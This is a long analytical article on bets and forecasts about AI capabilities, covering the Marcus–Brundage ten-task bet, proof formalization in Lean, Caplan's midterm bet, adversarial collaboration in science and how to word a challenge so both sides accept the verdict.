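The evidence on video games is mixed. The very low launch scores on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against AI meeting the bet's "almost any" standard, though they are now old and partly measure efficiency. Fable's success at Pokémon FireRed is weak evidence that AI can meet it, because that game is old and well documented, and the bet asks for new ones. The agents' wins at Slay the Spire 2 are better evidence, although their scaffold was apparently tuned to that one game.

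A clerk can check a legal brief for invented cases by looking up every citation. Lawyers would have to judge whether the brief is persuasive, and could compare it with human briefs without knowing which was which. One reader objected that a single clean brief could be a fluke and that the bet seemed "open to cherry picking". The terms use "reliably" for novels and programs but not for briefs, so Brundage could argue that one good brief is enough. Marcus could answer that a lawyer who invents a case in every tenth brief can't do the job. In September 2026, his first example of what machines still struggle with was avoiding fabrication, so he is unlikely to be lenient.

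The 16,000-line toolkit that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt suggests that length is no longer the main obstacle in programming. The "bug-free" requirement is a bigger problem, because expert programmers seldom meet it literally in a program of that size. But the bet apparently treats this as a task at the level of human experts, so the bettors probably meant professional quality. They also excluded programs that merely glue existing libraries together, though most software uses some libraries. A reader pointed out that 10,000 lines could be an operating system kernel or something far easier, such as a copy of the blogging site Substack, but had no good way to specify the difficulty.

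### Prizes and human involvement

AI's books, screenplays and discoveries have to be good enough for a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, but they don't have to win one. The bettors therefore don't need to wait for a prize committee, but the decision depends on the judges' taste. One reader suggested mixing an AI's book with prize-winning ones and asking people who had read none of them to pick out the AI's. That test has the same weakness as the Turing test, because a judge might recognize a superb book as AI-written by its style, or fail to recognize a mediocre one. Asking the judges to rank the books by quality would come closer to what the task requires.

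One success should be enough for each of these three tasks, because Marcus's April 2024 list described them as things that some of the most skilled people can do "at least occasionally". For the books, though, the wording mentions both fiction and non-fiction, which literally means at least one of each.

All three tasks also allow "little or no human involvement", but the cost limit allows ten person-weeks of effort. The bettors presumably meant people to spend those weeks setting up the system, not rewriting its chapters. They did not say whether an editor may choose the best of a hundred manuscripts.

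Human involvement will also be hard to establish afterwards. In August 2026, Ajeya Cotra examined in Planned Obsolescence whether AI could make a simple game from a one-paragraph prompt. Two AI models cited visual novels (illustrated interactive stories) that their sellers advertised as almost entirely AI-made. Cotra suspected that most had needed more human iteration than that implied. According to both models, AI had not met her harder target of a ten-hour text adventure as good as *Counterfeit Monkey* or a visual novel decidedly better than *Long Live the Queen*. Their answers are weak evidence, but they suggest that prize-level fiction from a short prompt was still some way off.

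The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the obvious candidate for the discovery task. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but few people would deny that the result is of that caliber. However, Alpöge guided the work for weeks, which is hard to describe as "little or no human involvement", and a proof of something most mathematicians already believed may not shift a paradigm. The reader who suggested the test with mixed books thought a specialized system like AlphaFold, whose developers won a Nobel for predicting the structure of proteins, could arguably do this task. But such a system would conflict with the rule against bespoke systems.

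### The amendment on proofs

The proof task originally required AI to convert "arbitrary" proofs from the mathematical literature. Taken literally, that word means a system fails the task if there is a single proof it cannot convert. A research paper may also rest on hundreds of pages of older results that nobody has put into a formal library, and the system would have to convert those too.

Litt raised concerns about how the task was set up and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had first framed it. Marcus and Brundage then published a narrower version:

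- The test uses only papers whose theorems and definitions are already in formal libraries, or can be traced back to them by reading at most N further pages.
- The AI gets 20 such papers from different areas of mathematics.
- It succeeds only if it converts all 20.

They called this "softening/clarifying". The change softens the task by excluding papers with too much missing background. It also replaces an impossible demand with a strict numerical threshold, under which 19 out of 20 is a failure. Because they made the change before anyone had a result, neither side can call it moving the goalposts.

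Others have interpreted the same word differently. In Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof*, a prediction market on the 2022 version of the task, an AI succeeds if it can convert at least 75% of the proofs posted that year in the mathematics sections of a large preprint archive. A system with a 75% chance of success on each of the bet's papers would get 20 out of 20 about 0.3% of the time. But Manifold's rule doesn't exclude papers with missing background, so the papers it covers would be harder on average.

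Even in the amended task, Marcus and Brundage left N "TBA" and didn't say who chooses the papers. The choice of N could matter a great deal. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested leading models on 341 formalization tasks from 24 advanced sources. Success depended less on the branch of mathematics than on whether a model could build the definitions and intermediate results that the library lacked. With a small N, the AI would avoid most of that work.

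### How close AI is to converting the 20 papers

By late 2026, mathematicians could do much of this with ordinary coding agents. *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (November 20, 2026), by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, offers a basic set of prompts for any paper under 150 pages that is self-contained apart from what is in Mathlib. That is close to the amendment's condition. They note that the special workflows they needed in February and March had become largely unnecessary.

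Alonso (2026), in *Weekly reads*, lists a larger example, the classification of finite simple groups, which he calls the longest proof in the history of mathematics and reports as formalized by the company Axiom. A week later he listed a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a huge online reference work on algebraic geometry. Axiom's prover had also solved 264 problems on the formalization leaderboard on Lean's website. Those problems come with the theorem already stated in Lean, so they test a system's ability to prove formal statements but not its ability to translate informal ones into Lean.

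The translation into Lean is the harder part to check. Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from the assumptions as written in the code. If the code adds an assumption or defines a term too narrowly, Lean will accept a correct proof of a weaker theorem than the one in the paper.

*Paper2Lean* (Liang, 2026) reports the result most like the bet's test. Its system turned 20 research papers into Lean projects, and all 20 compiled with no gaps in the proofs. But all the papers were on mathematical optimization, whereas the bet requires different areas. People also reviewed the projects and corrected places where the code did not match the paper. If the judges only check whether the code passes, the system got 20 out of 20 in one field. They should also check whether it states the right theorems, and by that standard the score before human correction was probably lower.

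Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* similarly warns that although Lean has checked the proofs in the collection, people still need to verify that the formal statements match the original ones. The collection covers thousands of papers, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI*, so people can't quickly check them all.

Sometimes the paper itself is ambiguous. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) describes a system that stops and asks the author whenever a statement has more than one reading, on the grounds that only the author knows what it should mean. Marcus could object that this is human help, but Brundage would have the better argument. The bet limits human involvement for books, screenplays and discoveries but not for proofs, and a few questions to an author fit easily within ten person-weeks.

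AI may therefore already be able to do the proof task, or be close to it. Someone could choose 20 papers and test this now, probably for far less than $1 million. On Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs*, the forecast chance of success before 2030 rose from 85% in December 2024 to 95.8% by August 2026, though that deadline is two years later than the bet's.

### Where the bet stands

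In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus was highly confident that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks that year, and he would not have been shocked if none were "reliably solved". Traders were less sure, and in September 2025 Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* showed a 28% chance that some AI would solve more than four by the end of the year. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus scored his forecast as correct, since no system had solved more than four "(or maybe any)". *2025 in AI predictions* also marked it correct.

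The bet uses the word "reliably" for only two of its ten tasks. In September 2026, Marcus put the number solved at "approximately zero" but didn't give a verdict on each task, so readers can't tell whether he required reliability for all ten. If he did, he was adding a condition that eight of the tasks don't state, though the judges could use their discretion to add it too. His count was easier to defend in September than it is now, because much of the strongest evidence on proofs appeared in October and November.

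*2025 in AI predictions* records Brundage's public forecast from 2025 of "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027. If that forecast is right, he would probably win the bet, but a system that is superhuman in "most respects" could still fail three of the ten tasks.

Marcus needs only three failures to win, and all three could be matters of fact, for example if AI at the end of 2027 still can't learn unfamiliar games, invents legal cases and leaves serious bugs in long programs. Brundage needs eight successes, so at least one must come from the books, the screenplays or the discoveries, which all depend on what the judges think deserves a prize. If the other seven tasks were certain and these three were independent, each of the three would need about a 55% chance of success for Brundage to have a 91% chance of winning. They are not independent, since a system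 that can write a great novel can probably write a great screenplay, so the chances would have to be higher.

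## How to word a challenge so that both sides accept the verdict

The bet between Marcus and Brundage leaves a panel to decide which books, screenplays and discoveries deserve a prize. Decision analysts look for gaps like this with the clairvoyance test, which imagines a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past and future but has no judgment. A question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. "AI will write a Pulitzer-caliber book by the end of 2027" fails, because the clairvoyant could know every word of every book and still not know whether any was Pulitzer-caliber. "A book written by AI will win a Pulitzer Prize by 2030" comes closer, though the clairvoyant would still have to ask how much human editing is allowed.

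### Closing loopholes before the result

In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill agreed to a bet whose wording is almost good enough for both sides to accept the verdict. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on very fast economic growth, and Moll and one other person staked $240,000 against it. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter through 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above its highest level as of a year earlier.

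Moll posted the clause about the previous peak. Without it, he could have lost the bet because of an ordinary recovery from a deep recession. MacAskill posted a clause that only humans count as people, in case official statistics one day count AI systems in the population, which would lower the figure per person. Each man had noticed the loophole that could hurt him, which is a good reason for both sides to write the terms. If the result is close, with the government's figures showing growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the third official estimate, and later revisions don't reopen the bet. If the government abandons the statistic, a neutral arbiter will decide the result, but the bettors have yet to name one.

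Even carefully written questions fairly often have to be annulled. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, estimate that this has happened to about 8% of questions on Metaculus. They built an AI system that writes forecasting questions and keeps only those that a separate AI checker rates highest for clarity. An expert who tried to settle 100 of these questions had to annul three because the data was missing, once because of a US government shutdown and twice because the permitted sources didn't publish it. A challenge should therefore name a second source, or a person who will decide the outcome if the first source fails.

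Bettors could also test their wording by inventing a dozen borderline results, asking several outsiders to judge each one from the written terms alone, and rewriting any terms that lead to disagreement. A picture of a man in a top hat looking at a bareheaded cat would have exposed the ambiguity in one of Alexander's prompts.

People can misread a question even if it passes the clairvoyance test. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a forecasting tournament that included a question on whether French or Swiss investigators would find polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, recalls that some forecasters read this as asking whether Israel had killed Arafat, and answered no. The investigators did find polonium, which could have got there in several ways.

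### Opponents who design the test together

Clear terms don't help if one side thinks the other chose the wrong test. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed that scientists who disagree should design and run their experiments together, which he called adversarial collaboration. His *Adversarial Collaboration* begins with a disagreement he had with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. The experiment would produce that result, and within minutes she would find a plausible way to reconcile it with her view. When she designed a test of his theory, he did the same.

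Before a test, people reason forward from their theory and can't see how it could produce the awkward result. Once they know the result, they can work backward from it to find the small extra assumption they need, which is much easier. Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit". If he is right, many people who move the goalposts are sincere. They see an objection they couldn't see before, so neither side should rely on its later sense of what was fair.

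In a later dispute, Kahneman and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig both wanted to win and didn't entirely trust each other. They chose Barbara Mellers as arbiter and afterwards published a protocol for others to use. The arbiter keeps the records, because opponents will argue about what they predicted. Both sides also accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may then propose one more experiment. This is a sensible rule because it lets the loser raise a new objection but requires a new test of it.

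The losing side in an adversarial collaboration rarely admits that it lost. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and the rest said it was complicated. Nobody said the results favored the opponent's view more than their own, and Isch and colleagues knew of no project in which one side had openly admitted thorough defeat. But 27 of the 29 would do it again, and most thought the work was better than their other research. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because nobody who had abandoned a project replied.

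Vitor and Litt both conceded their bets, and most of Levy's opponents paid promptly. One likely reason is that a bettor can admit losing under the agreed terms and still keep the theory, as Vitor did, while a scientist in Kahneman's position is under pressure to give up the theory itself.

### The Cogitate study of consciousness

The best-known adversarial collaboration tested two theories of how the brain produces consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, playing a central part. In integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and it is located mainly towards the back of the brain.

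Supporters of both theories joined neutral researchers in the Cogitate consortium. Before collecting data, they published their predictions, the criteria for passing and failing, and how they would interpret each outcome. Neutral teams then ran the experiments, as Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded their brain activity in three ways, including with electrodes inside the skulls of 34 patients.

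GNWT predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. None of 655 electrodes there recorded that pattern. IIT predicted that certain areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized for as long as the person saw the picture, but the synchrony was brief. Each theory also had some successes. The opponents had agreed which results would challenge each theory, but not how many challenges would amount to a defeat. Ferrante and colleagues gave no overall verdict. They published separate interpretations by the neutral researchers and each theory's supporters, and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

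The losing side of each prediction could still dispute the result. The experiment tested where and when brain activity should occur, not the mathematical or computational core of either theory, so a supporter could change the predicted location and keep the core. The researchers also had so few electrodes in the right places that they relaxed a planned rule, which had limited one analysis of synchrony to electrodes that the pictures activated. IIT's supporters objected that the change made the analysis less relevant to their theory. Ferrante and colleagues found similar results under the stricter rule, but only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that the prediction concerned. A measure of connectivity other than the agreed one fitted GNWT's prediction better.

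*Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that GNWT's supporters have since published their own reading of the data. Kahneman, who advised the project early on, had warned the team not to expect anyone to change their mind, even if the results clearly favored one theory (Monash Lens, *How does consciousness work?*). He thought such projects could still be worthwhile because other people might change their minds (Nautilus, *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness*). The same is true of disputes about AI, which have many more readers than participants. Following Kahneman's protocol, the consortium also ran a second large experiment, and was analyzing the results when the University of Birmingham published *Landmark study puts leading theories of consciousness to the test*.

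### A skeptic who set and graded the exam

A simpler design gave the skeptic almost complete control of the test. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan reported that ChatGPT had got a D on his latest labor economics midterm. He thought that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise. Caplan, in *AI Bet!*, gives the terms of his $500 bet with Matthew Barnett, who researched AI trends at Epoch AI:

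- By January 30, 2029, Caplan gives his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses.
- The AI takes each exam once, and Caplan grades it on the same scale as his students.
- Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five of the six.
- If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who can replace that exam with an earlier one.
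- If they exclude more than four exams, the bet is off.

Three months later, a reader gave GPT-4 the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100, which was enough for fourth place in the class and above the 60 needed for an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan at first suspected that his blog post about the exam had entered the training data. Friends assured him that there was no new training data, and he wrote that base rates had "clearly failed me". To settle the remaining doubt, he tried an exam from a class he had never taught before. Caplan called GPT-4 "the real deal" in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* after it got the top score, 74 out of 90.

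Caplan changed his mind within months, which few of Kahneman's adversaries did, but he didn't concede the bet. He gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. This is about right if the AI has a 90% chance of an A on each exam. If its chance of an A is p and the exams are independent, it gets at least five As in six with probability 6p⁵ − 5p⁶. At p = 0.9 that is 89%, which leaves Caplan 11%. Before he saw GPT-4's results, he had expected an even mix of As and Bs by 2029, or p = 0.5, which would have given the AI only an 11% chance of winning.

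Readers criticized Caplan's grading. He took five points off an answer about universal basic income, partly because GPT-4 had missed what he called the real point of an experiment with it, which was to convince believers that the policy is misguided. One reader said he was penalizing GPT-4 for disagreeing with his politics, and another suggested on Caplan's blog that a third party do the grading. The complaint is fair, but harsh grading made the A more convincing, because Caplan had a reason to withhold it. If GPT-4 had narrowly missed an A, having him as the examiner would have been a serious problem. The appeal only partly solves this, because the terms let Tabarrok replace an exam but not change a grade, and Caplan would grade the replacement too.

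Neither man said what winning the bet would mean. One reader thought exam results had little to do with the skills people need at work, so a skeptic could lose and still deny that AI was useful.

### Clauses and the objections they prevent

| Clause | Objection it prevents |
|---|---|
| The skeptic writes new items and keeps them sealed until the test | The system had already seen the test |
| The terms list the software, spending and human help allowed | Tools do not count |
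| The terms set a success rate and a number of trials | One success is not reliability |
| People attempt the same items under the same conditions | No person could have done that either |
| Independent judges don't know whose work they are judging | The judge wanted one side to win |
| Both sides sign a statement of what each result would and would not show | Something deeper was meant |

A skeptic who writes the items can't easily complain later that they tested the wrong thing. To prove that nobody has changed the items since, the skeptic can publish an encrypted copy, as the First Proof team did with its answers. The terms should also include a rule for leaked items. In her forecasts for 2026, Ajeya Cotra specified that if developers had trained the AI on Slay the Spire 2, the test would move to a similarly complicated game released later.

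Cotra also barred the developers from fine-tuning the AI (training it further) to play the game well, but she allowed it some time to learn the game, as a person would. For ambiguous cases, she allowed it as much computing as a person's pay for the same task would buy. She thought the exact budget usually wouldn't matter, because an AI either fails at any realistic price or succeeds very cheaply. The early o3 results on ARC-AGI are an exception, since the system passed the 85% mark only at a setting that cost thousands of dollars per puzzle. Where testing a forecast would cost too much, she planned to rely on friends who understand AI well. That is reasonable for a private forecast, but an opponent in a bet would want a say in choosing them.

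Stating error rates makes a challenge much clearer. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, gave a 40% chance that by the end of 2026 AI could watch a video of a chess game and tell whether a player had broken the touch-move rule, which requires players to move a piece they have touched. The AI has to miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and be about as reliable as a careful person who knows the rules. It also has to give reasonable grounds for its decision in more than 90% of the cases that people find ambiguous. Testers must have had "ample opportunity" to look for videos that fool it. These are good terms, but they leave out how long the search lasts and how many violations the AI must judge. It would have to catch about 300 in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 1%.

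Other items on their list are looser. Ren and Khoja gave an 85% chance that by the end of 2027 AI could write persuasive legal briefs "without hallucinating any cases". Like Marcus and Brundage, they don't say how many briefs. Their prediction that hallucination will be roughly a solved problem by the end of 2028 has useful exclusions. For example, an AI doesn't fail for citing a credible news report that the newspaper later retracts. But the prediction can come true in several ways. In one, a leading company shows that its model hallucinates about a hundredth as often as GPT-4. Another depends on what is "widely acknowledged". A skeptic could accept the company's measurement and still say that hallucination remains a problem.

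Blinding judges takes some ingenuity. In the study by Isch and colleagues, one arbiter analyzed the data and wrote up the results without knowing which experimental condition was which. For Caplan's bet, someone could have typed out the AI's answers and mixed them with students' answers.

### Marcus's prediction as a full challenge

Marcus predicted that counterexamples in image generation would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He asked Alexander, "Want another bet?" but didn't propose terms. The draft below is one possible set of terms, with Alexander or anyone else as the proponent.

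1. Marcus writes 400 prompts for simple line drawings. Each has at most five details, and for each detail he writes a neutral question such as "How many heads does the bear have?" He doesn't try the prompts on any AI, and he publishes an encrypted copy.
2. One group of adults sketches all 400. A referee drops any prompt that is ambiguous or that the sketcher got wrong, and picks 300 of the rest at random.
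3. On December 31, 2027, the proponent chooses an image generator that anyone can buy. It may use whatever tools are built in. It gets each of the 300 prompts once, from an ordinary customer account, and nobody rewrites a prompt or chooses among pictures.
4. A second group of adults sketches the same 300 prompts, to provide the human baseline.
5. Three teenagers look at each drawing, without seeing the prompt or knowing who or what made it, and answer the questions. A drawing fails if most of them give a wrong answer to any question.

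Using a second group of adults avoids a problem with the Winograd contest, whose organizers raised the human score by keeping only questions on which people agreed. The judges are teenagers because Marcus himself set that standard. Asking for line drawings makes it harder to tell the AI's work from people's.

Three judges are much better than one. Suppose a judge answers 2% of the questions wrongly. With five questions per drawing, a single judge would fail almost 10% of perfect drawings (1 − 0.98⁵), or about 29 out of 300. With three independent judges, a perfect drawing fails only if at least two make a mistake on the same question, which would happen to about 0.6% of perfect drawings, or two out of 300.

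The thresholds can come from Marcus's own account. Finding half a dozen failures in an hour, at one prompt a minute, means a 10% failure rate, which is a fair reading of "easy to find". At 2%, the same search would take about five hours, a fair reading of "much harder".

Sixty prompts are too few to tell these rates apart. If the proponent won with two failures or fewer and Marcus with three or more, the wrong side would win 12% of the time when the true rate was 2%, and 5% of the time when it was 10%. With 300 prompts there is room for a middle band:

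- the proponent wins if the AI fails on 10 prompts or fewer;
- nobody wins if it fails on 11 to 21;
- Marcus wins if it fails on 22 or more.

If the AI fails each prompt with the same probability q, independently of the others, the number of failures in 300 prompts follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k failures is (300 choose k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ. Each side's chance of winning is the sum of these probabilities over the values of k for which that side wins.

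| True failure rate | Expected failures | Proponent wins | No winner | Marcus wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 96% | 4% | practically 0 |
| 3% | 9 | 71% | 29% | practically 0 |
| 5% | 15 | 11% | 84% | 5% |
| 7% | 21 | 0.5% | 55% | 44% |
| 10% | 30 | practically 0 | 5% | 95% |

Each side therefore has at least a 95% chance of winning if its description of the AI is right, and almost no chance if the other side's description is right. The middle band covers rates such as 5%, which few people would call either easy or much harder.

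The human baseline checks that the prompts are as easy as Marcus says. If the second group of adults fails on more than 10 of the 300 prompts, the test is void and Marcus has to write simpler ones. The baseline also protects the AI from overly strict judges, because they would fail people's drawings too.

Marcus might object to the limit of five details, because his own prompt about five figures on a stage exceeds it. But raising the limit would make the test much harder. An AI that fails on 2% of prompts with five details would fail on about 6% of prompts with 15, if failures on different details are independent. That would mean about 18 failures on average, and the most likely outcome would change from a win for the proponent to no winner. If Marcus wanted longer prompts, both sides would have to choose new thresholds.

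The signed statement could be short. If the proponent wins, Marcus agrees that simple counterexamples were no longer easy to find in that product, and the proponent agrees not to call this mastery of compositionality. If Marcus wins, the proponent accepts his prediction about how easy the failures are to find, but not his explanation that large language models have inherent limits, because counting failures can't show what causes them. A win for Marcus also wouldn't show how often ordinary users see such errors, because he chose prompts he expected the AI to fail. Following Kahneman, the statement could also let the loser propose one further test, whose result both sides would publish without reopening the bet.

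The whole exercise would need 1,000 drawings. Three judges at a minute per drawing would spend 50 hours on them altogether.

### What precise terms cost

Most people want to know whether AI can follow instructions in general, which is hard to settle by a fixed date. Few care whether it can make 300 line drawings. Tetlock describes this as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. The growth bet has the same weakness, since its title refers to AI-driven growth but MacAskill's side would win whatever caused the growth.

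Tetlock's remedy is to ask a cluster of narrow questions that bear on a broad one. To learn whether China is becoming more aggressive, for example, forecasters could predict its defense spending, clashes over disputed islands and attempts to block US ships. The political scientist Margaret Levi objected that each event might have its own cause, so the answers might not support any broader conclusion. Tetlock agreed that they wouldn't prove the larger claim, but thought they should raise or lower its plausibility. Ideally, each side would say beforehand how much each answer would change its mind. He also suggested having each side write ten or twenty questions that it expects to answer better than its opponents. A side that also does better on its opponents' questions has clearly won.

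Choosing narrow questions that matter also takes work. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three especially accurate forecasters about whether AI will cause human extinction. They collected 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views, and estimated how informative each answer would be about the risk.

Another way to keep a broad question is to let a panel answer it. Tetlock mentions a proposal to have forecasters predict whether a panel of experts will say that Russia has become more aggressive. The question then has a definite answer without a definition of "aggressive", but that answer depends on what the panelists take the word to mean. Marcus and Brundage have accepted the same risk. They could reduce it by choosing the judges now and asking them to rule on a few invented cases, such as a prize-worthy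 novel that an editor picked from a hundred drafts. If either man disliked the rulings, he could ask for clearer terms while the result was still unknown.

A skeptic or proponent may also refuse any terms under which they could lose. According to Tetlock, a famous pundit has little to gain from a forecasting contest, because fans already expect a win. When Kahneman proposed a collaboration to two critics, one declined because he thought a controversy would be more interesting. Isch and colleagues suspect that scholars who doubt their own theories are especially reluctant to join, and suggest recruiting less prominent supporters instead.

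Other people accept a test but set the thresholds where they are unlikely to lose. In 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer, a skeptic, offered Alexander a bet that AI would not transform the economy by February 14, 2029. *zeshen's Shortform* quotes the conditions, all of which must hold for deBoer to win. They include unemployment of no more than 18% and total output no more than 35% above its February 2026 level. Critics objected that 18% was too high for him to lose on. His explanation, which appears on the economist Arnold Kling's blog, was that the United States had 15% unemployment in the pandemic, and he didn't want to lose because of a disaster unrelated to AI. This is a fair reason, but it means that AI could put millions of people out of work without making him lose the bet.

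DeBoer was less careful with another condition, that no official occupational category loses half its jobs. Kling pointed out in *AI and the Economy* that a tiny category might shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000 and decide the bet. Even so, Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, though he expected many or all of the benchmarks in the bet to fall within six to eight years.

Adjusting the odds can be better than adjusting the threshold. MacAskill's side accepted a demanding threshold of 15% growth because it stood to win four dollars for every dollar it risked. At those odds, the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of such growth above 20%, even if they think they will probably lose.
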